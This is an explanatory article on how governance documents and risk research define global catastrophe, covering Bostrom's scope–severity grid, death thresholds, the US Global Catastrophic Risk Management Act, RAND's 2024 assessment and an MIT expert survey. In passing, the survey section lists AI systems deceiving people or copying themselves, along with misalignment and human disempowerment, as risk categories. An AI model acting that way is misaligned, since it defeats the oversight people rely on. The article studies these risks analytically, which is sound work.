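# How AI governance defines civilisation-scale catastrophe: deaths, health, the environment and planetary boundaries

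## How a category of catastrophe is defined

AI governance covers the laws, company policies and expert advice through which people try to steer the development of artificial intelligence. Many of these documents define a worst class of harm, under names such as "catastrophic risk", "systemic risk" or "severe harm", and set conditions for what belongs in it. A developer's legal duties or a government's planning may begin only when a harm meets those conditions. Some conditions are based on deaths or financial losses, and others on whether a society could cope or on damage to the natural environment. There is no agreed standard, in law or in research, for a catastrophe that affects humanity as a whole.

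Much of the vocabulary comes from an older field of research on global catastrophic risk, which studies pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and other such dangers together. The term means a risk of serious harm to human well-being across the world. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) conceded at the start of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays by specialists, that the term "lacks a sharp definition".

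### Severity, scope and kind of harm

A definition of catastrophe has to specify how bad the harm must be, how far it must reach and which kinds of harm count. If a heatwave killed 50,000 people in one country and destroyed its forests, it would meet a threshold of 1,000 deaths but not a requirement for harm across the world. A definition that counted only deaths and money would not count the loss of the forests itself unless it were given a monetary value.

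Bostrom and Cirkovic describe the seriousness of a risk by its scope, intensity and probability, but they sort risks into categories by scope and intensity alone. An asteroid impact is therefore a global catastrophic risk however rarely asteroids strike. Rhodes, Baum and colleagues (2016), in *Resetting the frame*, take the same view and argue that such risks deserve attention for their potential damage, even where the probability seems low. Because a category based on severity includes unlikely events, rule-makers need another test to decide how much effort each risk deserves.

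### Bostrom's grid of scope and severity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom arranged scope and severity in a grid that writers on AI risk still reproduce. One example is in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025). The grid had six cells when it first appeared, in Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, and fifteen in his *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013).

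A risk has personal scope if it affects one person, local scope if it affects a geographical region or a distinct group, and global scope if it affects all or a large part of the human population. Trans-generational scope covers many generations, and pan-generational scope covers all or almost all future generations. Risks are also classified by severity. An imperceptible harm is barely noticeable, an endurable harm is significant but does not completely ruin quality of life, and a crushing harm causes death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life.

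| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational | | | Existential risk |
| Trans-generational | | | |
| Global | | Thinning of the ozone layer | |
| Local | | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | | | |

Bostrom fills the remaining cells with other examples, the mildest being the loss of a single hair. In the table, a recession and a genocide share a row because each strikes one region or group, but only the recession is endurable. Thinning of the ozone layer affects far more people than either, but Bostrom still rates it as endurable.

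For legal purposes the grid is coarse. It has no national level, so a flooded town and a ruined country are both local. Nor does it have an axis for the kind of harm. Bostrom's simplified framework measures seriousness by the value of persons' lives, which means that damage to an ecosystem counts mainly through what it does to people. (The 2008 book left the door slightly wider, with a reference to "other morally relevant beings".)

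*A New Typology of Risks*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), objects to Bostrom's severity levels on the grounds that "imperceptible" is a subcategory of "endurable", since anyone can endure what they barely notice. This is true in ordinary English, but the objection is weaker against Bostrom's own definitions, because he requires endurable harms to be significant, so the two levels do not overlap.

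### Global catastrophic risk and existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. On the 2013 grid, it must be crushing in severity and pan-generational in scope. Bostrom and Cirkovic treat existential risks as an especially severe subset of global catastrophic risks, which also include disasters that most people survive and disasters from which civilisation recovers.

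The two differ in whether humanity can recover, and Bostrom explains why this matters with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He supposed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit himself thought the difference between 99% and 100% was much greater, because survivors could rebuild, while extinction would also remove everyone who might have lived later. Bostrom calculates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length lie ahead. Cutting the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then save, in expectation, 100 million lives. This conclusion assumes that the value of lives adds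 up and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs. Bostrom states both assumptions openly, and many philosophers reject them.

Extinction is one of Bostrom's four classes of existential catastrophe. In "permanent stagnation", humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. In "flawed realisation", it reaches maturity in a bad form that cannot be put right, and in "subsequent ruination", it reaches maturity but later permanently loses its good prospects. An existential catastrophe could therefore happen without mass death, and even a war that killed billions might not qualify.

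*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises the 2002 typology for setting the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high", so that mass suffering on a planetary scale does not qualify if humanity survives it. The broader category of global catastrophic risk includes such events, which answers part of the criticism. But the criticism is also about priorities, and anyone who accepts Bostrom's arithmetic will still rank a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction above preventing almost any disaster with survivors.

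The boundary remains unsettled. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the rival definitions and asks, among other things, whether the loss should be defined in terms of potential or expected value. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, suggest global collapse as a possible lower bound, because nobody knows how a collapse would unfold in a world with weapons of mass destruction.

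### From 10 million deaths to a tenth of humanity

Bostrom and Cirkovic gave two markers for what counts as a global catastrophe. A disaster that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage, such as a major earthquake, does not qualify. One that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of economic loss, such as an influenza pandemic, does, even if some region of the world escapes unscathed. The two markers differ by a factor of 1,000, and the editors saw no need at that stage for a precise cut-off between them. Baum (2009), in a review of their book, nonetheless reported the definition as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damages "or more", which treats their example of a clear catastrophe as the minimum.

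In the following decade, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), written for the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation, set a much higher threshold. Its definition, as quoted by ScienceAlert, covers events or processes that would kill about a tenth of the world's population "or have a comparable impact". Rhodes and Kemp leave out comparable impacts and define a global catastrophic risk as any risk that plausibly leads to the loss of 10% or more of the global population.

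In a world of roughly 8 billion people, 10% is 800 million, which is 80 times the 2008 figure of 10 million (0.125% of the population). A disaster that killed 100 million people would be ten times the lower threshold but only an eighth of the higher one. The percentage threshold also changes with population, and would have been 200 million deaths in a world of 2 billion.

The influenza pandemic of 1918 counts as a global catastrophe under some definitions but not others. Grey and Segerie put its toll at 50 to 100 million, and Bostrom and Cirkovic list it among past global catastrophes. But it killed at most about one in twenty people then alive, according to a HuffPost article on the 2016 report, which is half the 10% floor. The same article puts the share killed by the Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian nearer to one in six. A pandemic as lethal as that of 1918 could kill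 400 million people today without meeting a strict 10% rule.

The choice of death threshold also affects geographic scope. The 2008 list of past global catastrophes includes the Taiping Rebellion and the famine of the Great Leap Forward, both in China. It also includes the Nazi genocides, although the grid in the same chapter classes genocide as local. These events seem to have qualified because of their very large death tolls rather than worldwide reach. A threshold of 800 million deaths makes this much less likely, since only India and China have enough inhabitants to meet it alone.

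Other writers use the same label but measure something different. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when the number of people *affected* approaches 10% of the global population and the harm becomes geographically widespread, but eventual recovery is still possible. Their examples include mass unemployment and AI-enabled surveillance of hundreds of millions of people. Neither has to kill anyone, so this threshold is much easier to meet than 10% dead. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, used no headcount and defined global catastrophic risks as those bad enough to worsen humanity's very long-term trajectory. A dramatic slowdown in the improvement of living standards worldwide could qualify.

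Because of these differences, some existential risks may not count as global catastrophic risks. Rhodes and Kemp's definition of an existential risk includes the drastic and permanent curtailment of societal progress. A permanent worldwide tyranny that caused few deaths could therefore meet that definition but not their definition of a global catastrophic risk.

### Classifying by what breaks

Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, sort scenarios by how they happen, which a death toll does little to explain. They ask which critical system a threat disrupts, how the disruption spreads around the world, and how people fail to prevent or contain it. They define a critical system as any system or process whose disturbance beyond a certain limit could significantly reduce "humanity's ability to survive in its current form".

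The worked example is an asteroid impact. People lack the technology to deflect the asteroid, which is the failure of mitigation. The impact raises dust that circles the globe, which is the mechanism of spread. The dust blocks sunlight long enough to undermine the food system, which is the critical system affected. If any one of these elements were missing, the outcome would change. For example, a regional crop failure that cannot spread falls far short of a global catastrophe.

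The critical systems form a hierarchy, from physical and biogeochemical systems up to ecosystems and the technical systems of society. Food and health systems are near the top. They depend on all the systems below them, sustain the human population at its present size and help it withstand shocks. Harm can spread through natural carriers such as air and water, through human networks such as air travel, and through self-replicating agents such as viruses and computer worms. A cyberattack that injures nobody directly could therefore belong in the classification if its effects cascade through power plants and shut down hospitals. Failures of prevention range from an individual's misjudgement to weak international enforcement. A pandemic that follows underinvestment in veterinary surveillance and one that escapes from a laboratory may affect the same organs, but they call for different policies.

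The method is useful when different causes lead to the same harm. Avin and colleagues mapped eight scenarios, including weaponised AI, and found that asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear war could all cut sunlight and cause mass starvation. Food production that works without sunlight would help in all three cases. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) take a similar approach to extinction risks, asking separately how a disaster starts, how it becomes global and how it reaches everyone. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) likewise consider society's vulnerabilities and exposure as well as the hazard itself.

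The scheme is incomplete as a definition, however, because the phrase "beyond a certain limit" does not specify the limit. Avin and colleagues leave the setting of safe bounds to future work, modelled on planetary boundaries, which are cautious limits on human pressure on Earth-system processes. Until those bounds are set, the classification can explain why a disrupted health system matters to civilisation, but a regulator cannot use it to determine when the disruption has become a catastrophe.

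### The severity grid and the catastrophe cell

Many governance documents handle several kinds of harm at once with a severity grid, a table that sets levels of severity against kinds of harm. It differs from Bostrom's grid, whose other axis is scope. The two markers from 2008 are enough to make a small one:

| Level | Deaths | Economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 10 million | $10 trillion |
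| Not a global catastrophe | 10,000 | $10 billion |

"Catastrophe cell" is a descriptive label, not an established term, for the box that says what counts as catastrophic for one kind of harm. The catastrophe cell for deaths is "10 million", and the one for economic loss is "$10 trillion". An event needs to reach only one of these thresholds, so a financial collapse that cost $12 trillion would count even if it killed few people.

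Every severity grid also involves judging which harms are equivalent. Both rows here treat one death as equivalent to $1 million of loss. To add a column for the environment, the designers would have to decide how much dead ocean or lost forest is equivalent to 10 million deaths, and they could not settle that using market prices or death counts. MIT's severity grid for AI risks extends well beyond these two columns and requires such decisions.

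A count of deaths can miss damage to the systems that keep people alive. A pandemic could kill fewer than 10 million people in its first year and still leave hospitals in most countries unable to function. On the small grid above, it would not yet have reached the catastrophe cell for deaths. "Civilisational health viability" is a second descriptive label, with no legal standing, for humanity's ability to keep its population alive and its health systems working. It is narrower than planetary health, an established term that also covers the state of the natural systems on which civilisation depends.

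## The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act and its first assessment

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became US law on 23 December 2022 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. It refers to harm to human civilisation but does not define that harm by a number of deaths or a sum of money. Its main provisions, sections 821 to 825 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code, require the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess the gravest risks to humanity and to plan for the basic needs of American civilians in a disaster. They place no duties on AI developers or any other company.

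### Four terms in the statute

The Act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as the potential for an outcome "that would result in human extinction". Its definition of existential risk is narrower than Bostrom's because it covers only extinction. A permanent worldwide tyranny would not be an existential risk under the Act, but it might well set civilisation back and so be a global catastrophic risk. Under Rhodes and Kemp's definitions, a tyranny that killed few people would be an existential risk but not a global catastrophic risk.

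Two further terms have a shorter or less certain reach.

| Term in the Act | Harm | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic incident | Extraordinary casualties or damage, mass evacuations, or severe disruption | "An area" |
| Global catastrophic and existential threats | Possible systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure, or significant harm to human civilisation | Not specified |
| Global catastrophic risk | Significant harm or a setback to human civilisation | The world |
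| Existential risk | Human extinction | Everyone |

The definition of threats refers to "critical infrastructure", which in federal law means systems and assets vital to the United States. Read literally, it would make a cyberattack that could bring down the American power grid a "global catastrophic" threat even if every other country were unharmed. That alone would not make the attack a global catastrophic risk, because the definition of risk requires harm at the global scale.

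The definition of a catastrophic incident contains a loose capacity test, which concerns whether those affected can cope with their own resources. Such an incident "may rapidly exceed resources available" to state, local and private-sector authorities. But Congress listed this among the things that a catastrophic incident "may include", so an incident can qualify without meeting this test.

A separate Senate bill, summarised in ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), also covered events that would "destroy" civilisation. The enacted law omits that word, which changes little because destruction is an extreme form of harm. The bill directed the President to establish an interagency committee, whereas the enacted law gives the leading role to DHS and FEMA.

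### The named hazards and what they leave out

The U.S. Code gives six examples of global catastrophic and existential threats: nuclear war, supervolcanoes, severe global pandemics, asteroid and comet impacts, "sudden and severe" changes to the climate, and intentional or accidental threats from the development or use of emerging technologies. The list does not name AI, but the last category covers it.

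Pandemics are the only health hazard on the list, which omits antibiotic resistance, chronic disease and the slow failure of health systems. Climate change is the only environmental process, and the phrase "sudden and severe" fits an abrupt climate shift better than decades of steady warming. The list does not mention biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, freshwater depletion or chemical pollution. The Act does not exclude these missing hazards, because the six listed are only examples and DHS must also compile a comprehensive list of potential threats, including very unlikely ones.

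Under the Act, an incident that severely disrupts the environment of one area can be a catastrophic incident even if nobody dies. The definition of global catastrophic risk has no equivalent wording, so the loss of all life in an ocean would count only if it harmed civilisation or set it back. The Act lists health services as a "basic need", along with food, water and shelter, but only for the US civilian population.

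### Assessment, annex and exercise

The Secretary of Homeland Security and the Administrator of FEMA must coordinate the assessment with senior officials from sixteen named departments, agencies and offices. The list includes Health and Human Services, the Environmental Protection Agency and NASA, but not the Department of Agriculture, although several of the named hazards could kill mainly through famine. The Secretary and the Administrator may add other participants.

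Under the U.S. Code, the first report was due to four congressional committees by 23 December 2023, and a new one is due every ten years. Each report must include expert estimates of the cumulative global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. DHS must do the same for the most concerning individual threats "where reasonably feasible and credible". DHS must also forecast whether the risk is likely to rise or fall significantly over the next ten years, and explain why.

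Planning is a separate duty. DHS must add an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan, one of the documents that set out how federal agencies work together in an emergency. The annex must contain a strategy for protecting civilians after a catastrophic incident. The planning assumptions in the U.S. Code are severe:

- Several levels of critical infrastructure are offline or destroyed, possibly including health care, energy and water.
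- State and local governments have suffered equally or can barely function.
- The armed forces are fighting elsewhere or cannot give significant help for some other reason.

FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year after DHS adds the annex, and DHS must report to Congress within a year after the exercise. Congress set no deadline for adding the annex, and neither of the other deadlines starts until DHS does so.

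The assessment covers civilisation worldwide, but the strategy focuses on people in the United States and includes other countries mainly as allies with which to exchange relief services and goods. The Act also gives the Secretary no new authority beyond coordinating the assessments and reports. If DHS concluded that a particular AI system threatened civilisation, it could tell Congress, but it could not use this law to stop the system's development.

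### How RAND interpreted a setback to civilisation

DHS and FEMA asked the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which the research organisation RAND operates for the department, to carry out the first assessment. RAND published it as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, by Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024). A RAND newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), presented it as new on 31 October, about ten months after the statutory deadline. The study does not necessarily represent official DHS opinion or policy.

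Willis and colleagues explained "set back" using the consequences in the Act's definition of a catastrophic incident: extraordinary casualties, disruption of government, economic damage, and harm to the environment and to morale. The list specifies the kinds of harm but not their scale. Congress wrote the definition for disasters in "an area", and a severe hurricane could produce every consequence on the list without setting back human civilisation.

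The assessment explained "civilization" mainly by describing its collapse, a relatively rapid breakdown of social and political order with a significant loss of stability and, generally, mass death, economic decline and the disintegration of government. It also quoted Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo, who define collapse as a society's loss of the capacity to maintain security, the rule of law and supplies of necessities such as food and water. Neither definition sets a minimum number of deaths. A world in which most governments could no longer supply food and clean water would fit the second definition regardless of how many people had died.

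In the assessment, collapse may result from a global catastrophe and may also be a step towards extinction. Survivors might lose the ability to deflect an asteroid, for instance, or be left with nuclear materials and pathogens they could not control. Willis and colleagues acknowledged that how a civilisation might recover is poorly understood.

The assessment also counted slow harms, giving the example of AI's continued integration into critical infrastructure, which might lead to collapse through damage that accumulates over a long period. This is hard to reconcile with its description of collapse as "relatively rapid", and it did not specify how slow a decline could be and still count as collapse. Without this extension, though, the assessment would have barely covered gradual damage to health systems or ecosystems.

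Willis and colleagues used the academic threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage as one measure among several. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, so a death count alone would make both global catastrophes. They reasoned that the threshold must refer to new events with a sudden onset, since civilisation has persisted despite these diseases. They were uneasy with this reading because it seems to exclude the gradual effects of climate change and could draw attention away from deaths that are already happening. They therefore added broader consequences, such as loss of government stability and quality of life.

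### Findings on the six hazards

The assessment reviews the unclassified literature on six hazards, based on structured keyword searches of research databases. Five of the hazards correspond to examples named in the Act. For emerging technologies, the assessment team chose AI and synthetic biology, and covered synthetic biology under pandemics.

| Hazard | Most significant consequences | Likelihood | Evidence |
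|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Makes nuclear, pandemic and climate risks worse; could destabilise society, government, the economy and infrastructure; possible human disempowerment | Deeply uncertain | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling |
| Asteroids and comets | Physical destruction; large impacts could damage the global ecosystem and cause human extinction | About 3,000 m across: once in 10 million years. About 300 m: once in 100,000 years | Geological record and astronomical observations |
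| Nuclear war | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths and billions of indirect ones; possible extinction through ecological damage | Estimates for this century range from negligible to above 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect effects |
| Climate change | Death, disruption and less stable ecosystems; slower economic growth | Warming of 2°C is likely; warming above 4°C has a probability below 1% | Robust for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades and tipping points |
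| Pandemics | Death and illness; economic and social disruption | No single figure; human behaviour raises the likelihood | Strong for a rise in natural pandemics, weak for accidents and engineered pathogens |
| Supervolcanoes | Damage to nature and ecosystems, then social instability and death | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that such eruptions occur; gaps on timing, place and global effects |

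The table gives long-run frequencies only for the two natural hazards. If those rates stay constant, the chance of a supereruption over the 30 years that Congress specified is about 0.2%, and the chance of an impact by a 3,000-metre object is about 1 in 330,000. The table gives no basis for calculating the chance of an AI or pandemic catastrophe, so its rows can't be combined into a cumulative risk. The Act requires a cumulative 30-year estimate, but the report has a heading "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities", and the team's stated list of tasks does not include that estimate.

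Willis and colleagues concluded that overall global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably keep increasing over the following decade. They expected the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay constant or fall. They judged that human activity was increasing the other four risks, although they were too uncertain about AI to determine by how much. They attributed these trends to the pace and nature of technological change, the maturity of global governance, failures of human development and interactions among the hazards.

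In applying the Act's definition to climate change, the first assessment describes 2°C of warming as catastrophic "on a local to regional scale but not globally", while warming above 4°C could produce catastrophic outcomes. Temperature rises across the whole planet in both cases, so the distinction must rest on how severe and widespread the consequences would be. The assessment's summary of findings does not specify how many regional catastrophes would make a global one.

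### Why AI is different from an asteroid or a pandemic

In 2024 there was no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, whereas astronomers can track asteroids and geologists can date old craters. Willis and colleagues wrote that the likelihood of an AI catastrophe depends on human decisions about the safety and use of AI systems, among many other factors. The likelihood of nuclear war also depends on human decisions and is nearly as hard to estimate, but scientists understand the direct effects of the weapons. For AI, evidence was scarce on both likelihood and consequences. Engineered pandemics are the most similar risk, because there was also little evidence on how likely they are.

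AI also overlaps with the other hazards. A pandemic could start with a pathogen designed using AI, and a nuclear war could start with a false missile warning that an AI system contributed to. The assessment's chart of geographic reach and quality of evidence therefore has two entries for AI, one for its effects on existing risks and one for "unaligned artificial general intelligence", a hypothetical system with broad human-level abilities whose aims conflict with people's. Anyone adding up the risks would have to avoid counting an AI-assisted pandemic twice.

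To prepare for asteroids, Willis and colleagues listed evacuation and coordinated planetary defence, and for pandemics, faster development of medical countermeasures. For AI, they listed ways to prevent or interrupt a disaster, such as human oversight of high-risk decisions, monitoring after deployment, the ability to roll systems back, and a pause in development until safety protocols exist. They considered the question of response and recovery "not applicable" for AI because the possible pathways and outcomes were too uncertain.

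The annex could be useful in some catastrophes caused by AI. Its planning assumptions describe failed power, water and health systems without specifying the cause, and stored food and backup communications would help after either an AI-enabled cyberattack or a volcanic eruption. The annex would be less useful against human disempowerment, a loss of control over events that might leave the infrastructure working, because relief supplies would not restore that control.

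RAND researchers later examined extinction more directly. They found that AI could cause human extinction but that this would be extremely difficult, according to *RAND Scientist*, a ConsumerAffairs article on the views of RAND physical scientist Michael Vermeer. The finding is much more relevant to existential risk as the Act defines it than to global catastrophic risk, which requires only significant harm to civilisation.

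### Borderline cases without a number

Under the Act, a pandemic that disabled hospitals in most countries would probably count as a significant harm to civilisation at the global scale, even if it killed too few people to meet a numerical threshold. A 300-metre asteroid that devastated a single populous country and killed 50 million people would easily pass that threshold, but could be harder to classify under the Act. Its classification would depend on whether the loss of one country, with its effects on trade, migration and food, set back civilisation worldwide.

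Congress did not define "significantly", "set back" or "human civilization", and it named no body to rule on disputes. Two competent teams could therefore reach different answers on the asteroid and both defend them from the text. In practice, the Secretary and the Administrator decide what to assess, with advice from other agencies and outside experts.

This matters less than it would in a law that imposed penalties, where a developer would need to know in advance whether an event qualified and a court would need a way to decide. Under this Act, the classification mainly affects what goes into a report. It does not affect the duty to prepare the annex, because Congress attached that duty to catastrophic incidents, which can be confined to the United States.

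The ten-year cycle is a more practical weakness, at least for AI. The next report is not due until December 2033. Geologists are unlikely to revise the frequency of supereruptions much by then, but the first assessment's findings on AI rest on literature available in 2024, and the assessment lists the pace of technological change as one of the main influences on the risk.

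## The MIT severity grid and the survey of 272 experts

Unlike Congress's definition of a global catastrophe, a severity grid used at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) includes numbers. They cover deaths, financial loss and property damage, while seven other kinds of harm have mostly verbal conditions. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the grid to ask 272 experts how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The 24 risks come from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to the researchers, did not influence the analysis.

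### Five levels and ten kinds of harm

Saeri and colleagues adapted the grid from a framework by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and from severity scales by the researcher Simon Mylius. Three of the grid's ten columns cover injury and death, money, and nature.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Environmental damage |
|---|---|---|---|
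| Negligible | No injuries, or minor ones | Under $10,000 | None, or minor and reversible |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Moderate and mostly reversible, up to significant and partly reversible |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Major long-term effects, up to severe damage to an ecosystem (example: endangered species) |
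| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Widespread ecosystem collapse, up to irreversible habitat damage (example: extinct species) |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Devastation on the scale of a continent, up to global ecological collapse |

Most cells in the grid contain a range, so harm qualifies for the top severity level once it reaches the lower end of that level's range. For the environment, the lower end is "continental-scale devastation", which is well short of the collapse of the whole biosphere.

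The environmental column gives no area, number of species or recovery time, so each expert had to decide how much of a continent must be ruined, and how badly, for the damage to be catastrophic. The lower levels depend largely on whether nature can recover, while the top level depends on how far the damage extends. The extinction of a species is an example of severe damage, one level below catastrophic. The devastation of Australia would presumably qualify as catastrophic even though it is a single country. The death of most life in an ocean is harder to classify, because the column measures extent in continents.

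The top two levels for the other seven kinds of harm are:

| Kind of harm | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Regional to national collapse | Continental to global collapse (example: several countries without power) |
| Property | $100 million to $10 billion | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more |
| Toxic or malicious content | Large coordinated attacks, up to mass radicalisation | Societal breakdown, up to a global breakdown of truth and trust |
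| Differential treatment | Systemic oppression, up to apartheid-like conditions | Systemic oppression worldwide |
| Human and civil rights | Systematic violations affecting up to millions of people | Complete abolition of rights, up to a global human rights catastrophe |
| Democratic norms | Breakdown of institutions and authoritarian takeover | Global democratic collapse, or authoritarian lock-in |
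| Privacy | Breach affecting over 1 million people, up to the collapse of privacy in a society | A total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy |

The geographic scope required for the catastrophic level differs between columns. Oppression must be worldwide to qualify, but a total surveillance state could exist in one country. A million deaths or a loss of $100 billion counts wherever it happens. A disaster in one rich city, as damaging as a large earthquake, could therefore reach the top level through financial losses alone.

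The grid has no column for health. Deaths and injuries belong under physical harm, while the failure of health services belongs under infrastructure, where "hospitals unable to function" is an example of *substantial* damage. Hospital failures across several continents would probably reach the top level as a global infrastructure collapse. A disease that disabled 100 million people without killing anyone would be only minor in the physical column, where the higher levels are only for casualties, but it would probably still count as a catastrophe because of its cost.

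### How the thresholds compare with older ones

The grid's catastrophe thresholds for deaths and money are much lower than the figures in Bostrom and Cirkovic's example of a clear global catastrophe. One million deaths is a tenth of their 10 million, and $100 billion is a hundredth of their $10 trillion. Both thresholds fall between the two markers they set in 2008. The threshold of a tenth of humanity is about 800 times the grid's threshold for deaths.

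The grid also equates each death with less money at the catastrophic level than at the severe level. The severe level begins at about 100 deaths or $100 million, or $1 million per death, the same rate as in the 2008 markers. At the catastrophic level, a million deaths correspond to $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. Keeping the earlier rate would require a financial threshold of $1 trillion, so a financial loss reaches the top level more easily than a death toll does.

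The financial cell is also ambiguous because it pairs the phrase "economic collapse" with a figure of $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of the world's annual output. A large economy can lose that much without collapsing, so an expert who went by the number would give a higher probability than one who went by the words.

### The Delphi panel

Saeri and colleagues collected the estimates with the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. After each round, the organisers show them the group's answers and reasons, and the experts may revise their own answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a prominent colleague, and seeing each other's reasons can resolve disagreements caused by a misread definition.

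The panel came from 37 countries and included academics, government officials, company staff and people from civil society. Each participant needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions on AI risk or governance. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts (79%) completed all three.

Participants rated severity only in the areas where they declared expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 163 for lack of transparency in AI systems to 34 for environmental harm.

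For each risk, experts divided 100 points among the five levels based on how likely they thought each was over the next five years. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the survey with the University of Queensland, instructed experts that if a risk could cause several types of harm, they should use the highest level that any of those harms reached.

The researchers averaged the points across experts and used the share on the top level as the probability of catastrophe. They also calculated a mean severity by numbering the levels from 1 to 5 and weighting each by its points. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert gives 20 points to negligible harm, 30 to minor, 30 to substantial, 15 to severe and 5 to catastrophic. The levels contribute 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25, for a mean severity of 2.55.

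Experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no measures specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make realistic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short because they feared a budget figure would anchor experts' answers. They accept that experts may have imagined different policies as a result.

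### Estimates for 2030

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. The five risks with the highest mean severity were:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
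| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people using AI to cause harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers what AI systems can do, such as deceiving people or copying themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, accident or a system's own aims. "Competitive dynamics" covers the pressure that a race puts on companies and states to release unsafe systems.

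The intervals come from bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the experts' answers to estimate how much the average depends on who happened to be on the panel. They don't show how much the experts disagreed, and they can't correct for an error that most of them shared. The interval for false information extends below 10%, so its place among the 18 is uncertain.

Ranking risks by mean severity can give a different order from ranking them by the chance of catastrophe. Suppose one expert assigns 0, 10, 50, 30 and 10 points to the five severity levels, from lowest to highest, and another assigns 10, 15, 20, 35 and 20. Both answers have a mean of 3.4, but the second gives catastrophe, the top level, twice the probability. The published results show the same effect for AI misalignment, in which a system acts against human goals. It is missing from the top five by mean severity, but its chance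 of catastrophe fell by 8 percentage points to 9% under mitigations, so it must have started at about 17%, well above the figure for false information.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* overlooks this difference and presents the five as the risks with the highest probabilities. It also gives a one-in-five chance that AI will acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm on a scale that could kill millions. But the experts' estimates included catastrophes with no deaths, such as a $100 billion loss, and the published averages do not separate these from catastrophes that kill people.

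With pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points for every risk. Five risks still had a more than 10% chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralisation (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 risks stayed at or above 5%.

### Environmental harm at 17% and 12%

The panel's estimate for environmental harm was 17% under business as usual, according to PPC Land's trade press article *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. Saeri and colleagues put it at 12% with pragmatic mitigations. They plot the intervals for risks outside the top five in a supplementary chart.

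Competitive dynamics began at almost the same level, 16.6%, but fell to 7%. Saeri and colleagues caution that risks with higher starting values had more room to fall, but that cannot explain the gap between two risks that started so close together. More likely, the experts thought cost-effective measures would do less about AI's environmental footprint than about competitive dynamics. With only 34 raters, though, a few people could account for part of the difference. One expert who moved 40 percentage points of probability into the catastrophic level would raise the group's average by more than one point.

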